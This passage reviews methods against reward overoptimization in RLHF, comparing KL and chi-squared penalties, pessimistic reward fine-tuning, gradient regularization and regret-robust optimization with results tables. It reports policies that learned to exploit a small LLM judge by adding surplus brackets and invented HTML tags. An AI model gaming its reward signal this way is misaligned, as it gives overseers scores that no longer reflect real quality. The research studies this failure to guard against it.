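Developers can also apply pessimism at inference time by choosing among sampled responses without changing the model's weights. Aouad and colleagues cite *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Huang, Block and others, on this approach. The selection rule affects the true reward. In the three-response example, best-of-100 returns C whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 63% of the time, and the average true reward is about −0.27. At $c=0.27$, $\lambda$ is zero, so the chi-squared policy is equivalent to sampling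 from the reference policy and accepting each response with a probability proportional to its score. C is then only five times as likely to be accepted as B, and the average true reward is 0.81.

### Support in the data and sharp peaks

KL and chi-squared penalties measure distance from the reference policy, which is only a rough guide to where the reward model is accurate. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) model the reward model's training data directly, by giving the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in those data. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the data do not support in its context and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

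In principle, the policy can therefore move any distance from the reference within the supported region. Dai and colleagues prove that it improves steadily until it is the best policy in that region. The caution is in a value estimate, but the result is the same as a hard limit on which responses the policy may give.

To check whether unsupported tokens identify unreliable scores, they compared responses generated during training with the starting model's responses. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of the comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% otherwise. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of three sizes. Their method achieved the highest gold reward at every size, ahead of a KL penalty and two kinds of cautious ensemble. Policies trained with it also kept improving at KL distances where the KL-penalized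 policies had already declined.

A language model rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the method needs a cutoff in practice. It also does not correct errors on supported responses, where the reward model still disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. And an answer can be strange as a whole even if each token is plausible given the ones before it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* constrains training without measuring any distance between policies. It assumes that small changes in a response rarely change its true quality much, so if the learned reward jumps between two similar responses, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one of them. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the expected reward, which steers training away from sharp peaks. The theory applies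 to continuous actions with normal noise, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments. The method does not help if the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region.

On a general instruction-following task, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained without regularization won 44.2% of comparisons against reference answers. The win rate was 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with reference resets and 59.2% with gradient regularization. GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so any bias in its judgments was treated as true quality.

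Reference resets worked better on Reddit summarization, where a gold model judged the results. They raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, and those of two of three other models by 8 and 16 points. No single $\beta$ matched them, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds and not from a weaker penalty. As the gradient shrank late in each round, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses improved.

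### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers of large models have stopped using the KL penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that DAPO, a popular training algorithm, omits the penalty and that DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of only 0.001.

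These runs do not show that a learned reward is safe without a constraint. A program that checks a final answer against the known solution applies the same test to every response, however unusual. It therefore remains as accurate when the policy moves away from the reference policy, and the penalty mostly slows learning. A learned reward, however, can become less accurate as the policy moves.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* compared the two cases on the same school-level mathematics problems. One reward came from a rule-based check, and the other came from a small language model that judged each answer with the correct solution in front of it. The table shows the policies' actual accuracy after training:

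| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Dropping the KL penalty did no harm with the rule-based reward, and it helped the smaller policy. With the judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularization. In such runs the policies learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge was only a prompted model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have taken longer to exploit, but this learned reward failed in the way the theory predicts.

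Overoptimization can occur even with a rule-based reward. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO and found that its accuracy on training problems kept rising while its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint with different KL coefficients, using that checkpoint as the reference policy. Coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement.

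According to *ARMOR*, the KL penalty for abandoning good responses is small. If the reference policy uses ten valid methods for a problem equally often, a policy that uses only one of them has a KL divergence of just 2.3 nats. *ARMOR* therefore adds a correct answer from the reference policy to every group of training samples, so that the policy keeps learning from methods it might otherwise drop.

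## Whether one safeguard makes the other unnecessary

Developers can make the reward model pessimistic, penalize the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, or do both. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a pessimistic ensemble of reward models with a small KL penalty worked better than either alone. Three more recent papers argue that developers can drop one of the two, but the papers disagree about which one and don't all measure success the same way.

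### Training a reward model against its own optimizer

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a good enough pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts from an ordinary reward model and trains it against best-of-$n$ sampling. Let $\pi_{n,r}$ be the best-of-$n$ policy for a reward model $r$, and let $L(r)$ be the usual loss on the human comparisons. PET solves

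$$\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi_{n,r}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]+\lambda L(r)\Big\}.$$

The first two terms lower the scores of the responses the optimizer picks, relative to the reference policy's responses. The last term keeps the reward model consistent with the comparisons. This objective resembles the adversarial objective of Liu and colleagues but has no KL term.

Training a policy and a reward model against each other is usually unstable, because each keeps changing the other's target. With best-of-$n$, only the reward model needs training, because picking the response with the highest score under $r$ already maximizes $r$ among the $n$ responses drawn. In each update, PET draws 64 responses per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, and draws one more response from the reference policy. It then adjusts the reward model to narrow the gap between the two scores while still fitting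 a batch of comparisons.

In the earlier three-response example, response C has a reference probability of 1%, a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of −1, while the learned rewards of A and B, 0 and 1, are correct. C appears among 64 samples 47% of the time, and best-of-64 then returns it, so PET lowers its score sharply. The comparison data does little to counter this, because only 2% of the comparisons involve C. If C won all of those by luck and $\lambda$ is 10 per comparison, as in the paper, the exact minimum puts both B and C 0.56 points above A.

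PET removes C's lead over B but leaves the two tied, because best-of-64 stops returning C as soon as its score drops below B's, and nothing then lowers that score further. A policy that maximizes this reward without a penalty could choose either one, so its true value could be anything from −1 to 1. With a KL penalty at $\beta=1$, the policy gives C a probability of 1.3% and has a true value of 0.61, compared with −0.05 with the original reward model. In this example, PET corrects the large error and the reference policy breaks the remaining tie.

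### The two-by-two experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the claim on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters for both the policy and the reward model. They trained policies with PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward, with and without a KL penalty. A language model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. The table gives the policies' win rates, with their KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses:

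| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic reward | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The starting model had a win rate of 25.6%. Training without either safeguard pushed the win rate far below that. Either safeguard alone raised it to about 40%, and using both gave a lower win rate than using one.

The clearest result is that pessimistic fine-tuning prevented the collapse caused by the ordinary reward model (40.8% versus 7.2%), even though the policy had moved very far from the reference. A large KL divergence therefore does not prove overoptimization. The evidence that the pessimistic reward is better than a KL penalty is much weaker, since the two best cells differ by only 0.6 points. Over two random seeds, the averages were 41.4% and 40.5%, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.3. The judge preferred the PET policy's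 summaries to those of the KL-penalized policy 57.2% of the time, but was almost evenly split between PET and DPO.

The two policies trained with a KL penalty moved about equally far from the reference policy, but the one with the pessimistic reward did worse. PET may therefore have discarded some useful information near the reference policy. In the example above, it similarly shrank B's lead over A from 1 to 0.56, although the original lead was correct. But the paper lists only one KL coefficient, 0.05, and another might have suited the pessimistic reward better.

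In a second test, the policy had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. The model that labeled the training data also scored the results, so the true objective was known. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. Adding a second seed lowered PET's average to 96.1, which implies that the second run scored about 93.9, below DPO's average.

An AI judge may also miss flaws that people would notice, or favor the same styles as the trained policy. That risk grows as the policy moves into unfamiliar text, and the PET policy was 114 nats from the reference. Best-of-64 sampling, the optimizer that PET trains against, stays within about 3.2 nats of the model it samples from, so PPO took the policy well outside the region where PET training had searched for overestimated responses. That worked in this case, but a larger policy or a longer run could reach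 errors that best-of-64 never does.

The theory behind PET doesn't cover that step either. Xu and colleagues state a guarantee for best-of-$n$ sampling on the pessimistic reward, but not for PPO policies. Under the guarantee, this sampling does nearly as well as any other best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons. They assume that the true reward belongs to the model class and lies between $-R$ and $R$, and the bound contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$.

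The proof also has a gap, because it treats the final reward model as the worst plausible one for the final policy, whereas PET finds the reward model under which the best available policy scores lowest. These are the same if the set of rewards is convex and the optimizer has a single best choice. But the set of rewards a neural network can represent is generally not convex, and in the example with B and C the optimizer has more than one best choice.

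When Xu and colleagues used best-of-$n$ for the final policy as well, PET raised the win rate at every sample size they tried:

| Samples per prompt | Ordinary reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

Here the final optimizer, best-of-$n$, is the one PET trained against, so the test matches the method's design. The improvement therefore does not require a KL penalty, although best-of-$n$ itself limits the divergence.

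### Plain estimates under a KL-penalized goal

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They prove that if developers keep the KL penalty, the reward model needs no pessimism, so developers can fit it by maximum likelihood and optimize against it without adjustment.

Their argument starts from the formula for the best KL-penalized policy. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any estimate $\hat r$,

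$$\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The numerator and $Z$, its average under the reference policy, both lie between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. Their ratio therefore lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, however wrong the estimate is. In an ordinary bandit, one lucky trial can move all the probability to a nearly untested arm, but a KL-penalized policy can raise a response's probability above its reference value by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover, to some degree, every policy that training could produce.

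The second part of the argument concerns the size of the loss. Wu and colleagues define a policy's value as its true reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\pi^*$ is the best policy by this measure, the loss from using $\hat\pi$ instead is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This divergence is zero when the estimate is right and grows with the square of a small error. Combining that with the bounded ratio gives

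$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{\beta}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big].$$

The squared error of a well-specified reward model shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ comparisons, so the regret does too. Plug-in control beat its robust alternative for the same reason. Earlier work obtained the $1/n$ rate with pessimistic estimates, which often take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues show that the plain estimate also achieves it.

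The result depends heavily on $\beta$. Their theorem for the Bradley-Terry model asks for a number of comparisons proportional to

$$\frac6\beta\,e^{2/\beta+1}.$$

The table shows how this factor grows, along with the largest possible change in a response's probability:

| $\beta$ | Largest probability ratio | Factor in the required sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,800 |
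| 0.2 | 148 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 79 billion |

The allowed ratio depends on $\beta$ relative to the range of the rewards. If rewards range over 5 points instead of 1, a $\beta$ of 1 already allows a ratio of 148. The theorem gives sufficient sample sizes, and the real requirement may be much lower. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential constants are needed. But at small values of $\beta$, the theorem gives developers no practical assurance that they can do without pessimism.

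The theorem also assumes that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one. The inequality for $J$ doesn't need this assumption, so it applies even when the reward model is misspecified. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy levels off at 0.1, the regret at $\beta=1$ is at most 0.027. At $\beta=0.2$ the bound is 7.4, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. A strong KL penalty therefore limits the regret caused by a persistent error in the reward model, but a weak one may not.

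Wu and colleagues extend the result to preferences that don't follow a single score, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They look for a policy that no opponent can beat, with a KL penalty on both sides. The plain estimate is again enough, but the corresponding factor at $\beta=1$ is about 95,000 instead of 120.

Their experiments provide little evidence about pessimism because they tested a plain estimate against an optimistic one, the usual alternative when the learner can collect new comparisons as it goes. On simulated problems with six possible actions and $\beta=1$, the two performed similarly, with slightly higher regret for the plain estimate.

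### Whether the KL term is part of the goal

Because $J$ includes the KL penalty, a policy can have zero regret under $J$ and still miss some of the available reward. Suppose a prompt has two equally common responses with true rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and $\beta=0.5$. The best policy under $J$ gives the better response only 55% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.045 lower than if it always gave that response, and more data will not change this.

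Whether that counts as a loss depends on why the developers use the penalty. If they want the model to stay close to the reference for reasons other than reward error, such as preserving the variety of its answers, $J$ is the right measure. If they use the penalty only to guard against errors in the reward model, they should judge the policy by its true reward, as the chi-squared guarantee of Huang and colleagues does.

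One can convert a guarantee about $J$ into a guarantee about true reward. For any comparison policy $\pi$, rearranging the definition gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\le\;\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term on the right is the regret that Wu and colleagues bound, and the second is the loss in true reward due to the penalty. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the second term but makes the bound on the first grow exponentially. To keep both small, $1/\beta$ can rise only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $n$, so halving $\beta$ roughly squares the number required. The resulting bound on regret in true reward shrinks like $1/\log n$. Huang and colleagues proved that the KL-penalized method in their counterexample can do no better than this, while the bound for their chi-squared method shrinks like $1/\sqrt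 n$ when the data cover the comparison policy. Their results are consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, which bound only the first term and not the total loss in true reward.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, adds a third measure, the true reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest. This measure leaves out the KL term and is unaffected by errors in the probabilities of the other responses. Kang proves that when the data are drawn from the reference policy, the expected loss from a plain estimate shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

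Under strong assumptions, that seems to remove the need for either safeguard, since picking the top-ranked response is plug-in optimization. The model class must contain the true reward, and for every prompt and every reward function in the class, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin. The rate of the exponential decline also depends on how easily the data can reveal that a reward function is wrong. A reward function that is wrong only about a response that appears once in a million samples fits the data almost as well as the true one. With rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem's bound then becomes useful only after on the order of $10^{15}$ comparisons. The counterexamples to plug-in optimization rely on such responses and make them rarer as the dataset grows, which a fixed model class with a fixed margin rules out.

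In a simulation with six actions, all equally common under the reference policy, Kang found that the loss fell quickly and that an exponential curve fitted it better than one proportional to $1/n$. A language model's responses are far from equally common, so the simulation leaves out the main source of difficulty.

### Minimizing worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues object to both usual safeguards. They call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy can follow a wrong reward but leaves the reward wrong. They would rather correct the signal the policy optimizes. But they consider standard DRO, which maximizes the worst-case value, too pessimistic. Their alternative, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), minimizes the worst-case regret.

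For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. The true rewards may be $\hat r+e$ for any error vector $e$ whose absolute entries add up to at most $\delta$. An adversary chooses the errors to make the policy look as bad as possible next to some rival response $i$. The regret against that rival is

$$\hat r_i-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j+(1-\pi_i)\,e_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_j e_j.$$

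Raising the rival's reward by one point adds $1-\pi_i$ to the regret. Lowering the reward of another response $j$ by one point adds $\pi_j$, which is never larger than $1-\pi_i$. The adversary therefore spends the whole budget on the rival, and the worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_i\{\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

With the same error set, the adversary in standard DRO lowers the reward of the response the policy uses most, while in DRRO it raises the reward of a promising response the policy underuses.

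Take the three options with estimated values of 10, 9 and 5, and let $\delta=3$. Putting all the weight on the first option has a worst-case regret of 2, since the second might really be worth 12. Splitting the weight equally between the first two options, as standard DRO does, also has a worst-case regret of 2, because the first might be worth 13. The best choice is to give the first option two thirds of the weight and the second one third, which lowers the worst-case regret to 1.33. The next table compares the two methods:

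| $\delta$ | Weights under standard DRO | Value if the estimates are right | Weights under DRRO | Value if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 9.50 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 9.67 |
| 12 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 8.00 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | 9.17 |

Standard DRO weights the responses it uses equally, while DRRO gives more weight to those with higher estimated rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, DRRO's policy has a true value at least as high as that of standard DRO's policy at every $\delta$.

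But overoptimization often involves a wrong ranking. In the example with the overrated response C, DRRO gives C the largest share at every budget, so its true value is always negative. For $\delta$ above 9, it equals $-4/\delta$. In that range, standard DRO gives each response a third and gets a true value of 0, while an ordinary KL penalty with $\beta=2$ gets 0.48. The KL penalty does better here because, unlike the other two, it uses the fact that C was rare under the reference policy.

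The same omission matters when the budget $\delta$ is large. As $\delta$ grows, DRRO's ideal policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses. For a language model, nearly all of those are meaningless strings of tokens. The practical algorithm avoids this because it compares only responses that the current policy has produced.

### Regret robustness as a reward bonus

DRRO places its caution in the decision, but Wang and colleagues implement it as a change to the reward. Minimizing the worst-case regret is the same as maximizing

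$$\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\max_i\{\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\}.$$

The derivative with respect to $\pi_i$ is $\hat r_i$, plus a bonus of $\delta$ if $i$ is the response that attains the maximum. Training can therefore proceed as usual once the algorithm adds this bonus to that response's reward.

Since no one can search all possible responses for the maximum, the algorithm samples 16 responses per prompt. The "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one of them, and the "soft" version spreads it over the group, with larger shares for responses that have high learned rewards and low probabilities. GRPO then trains the policy on the adjusted rewards. The bonus adds negligible computation, but it depends on the current policy, so developers can't build it into a reward model beforehand.

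The bonus works in the opposite direction to a pessimistic reward. A lower confidence bound deducts points from poorly tested responses, while DRRO adds points to a high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. In the example with C, the hard bonus goes first to C, the overrated response, so the policy moves towards it faster.

Wang and colleagues drop the KL penalty but still use the policy's distance from the reference policy to decide how much caution to apply. They expect the reward model's errors to grow with that distance, so their best version sets $\delta$ to 10 times the estimated KL divergence. They justify this with an inequality that bounds the policy's average reward error by its KL divergence and a term for errors under the reference policy.

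They tested DRRO with a Qwen policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a learned reward model of about 184 million. A larger reward model provided the gold scores. The table shows each method's highest gold reward during training, as an improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus, budget tied to KL | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
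| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The best version of DRRO beat GRPO by 0.16 and standard DRO by 0.64. Standard DRO did worse than PPO with no robust correction, which supports the claim that worst-case value can be too pessimistic for RLHF. But the hard version of DRRO, which follows the exact worst-case regret formula most directly, also finished below GRPO and PPO, so the gain over GRPO depends on the soft bonus, the changing budget, or both.

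Tuning may explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues used the gold model to help choose DRRO's settings, searching over five budget coefficients and four degrees of smoothing. They report no comparable search for GRPO. Developers who have only human comparisons would find it harder to choose these settings.

The advantage also varied with the quality of the learned reward. In the main experiment, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. With a larger reward model that agreed on 95.2%, the methods gave similar results because there was little error to guard against. With a weaker reward model that agreed on 73.6%, overoptimization was more severe and the methods differed more.

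Every run set the KL penalty to zero, so these experiments don't show whether DRRO is better than the penalty it is meant to replace. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. If the same holds here, a well-chosen penalty would bring GRPO close to its peak of 1.27 and keep it there, but DRRO would still be ahead by 0.16.
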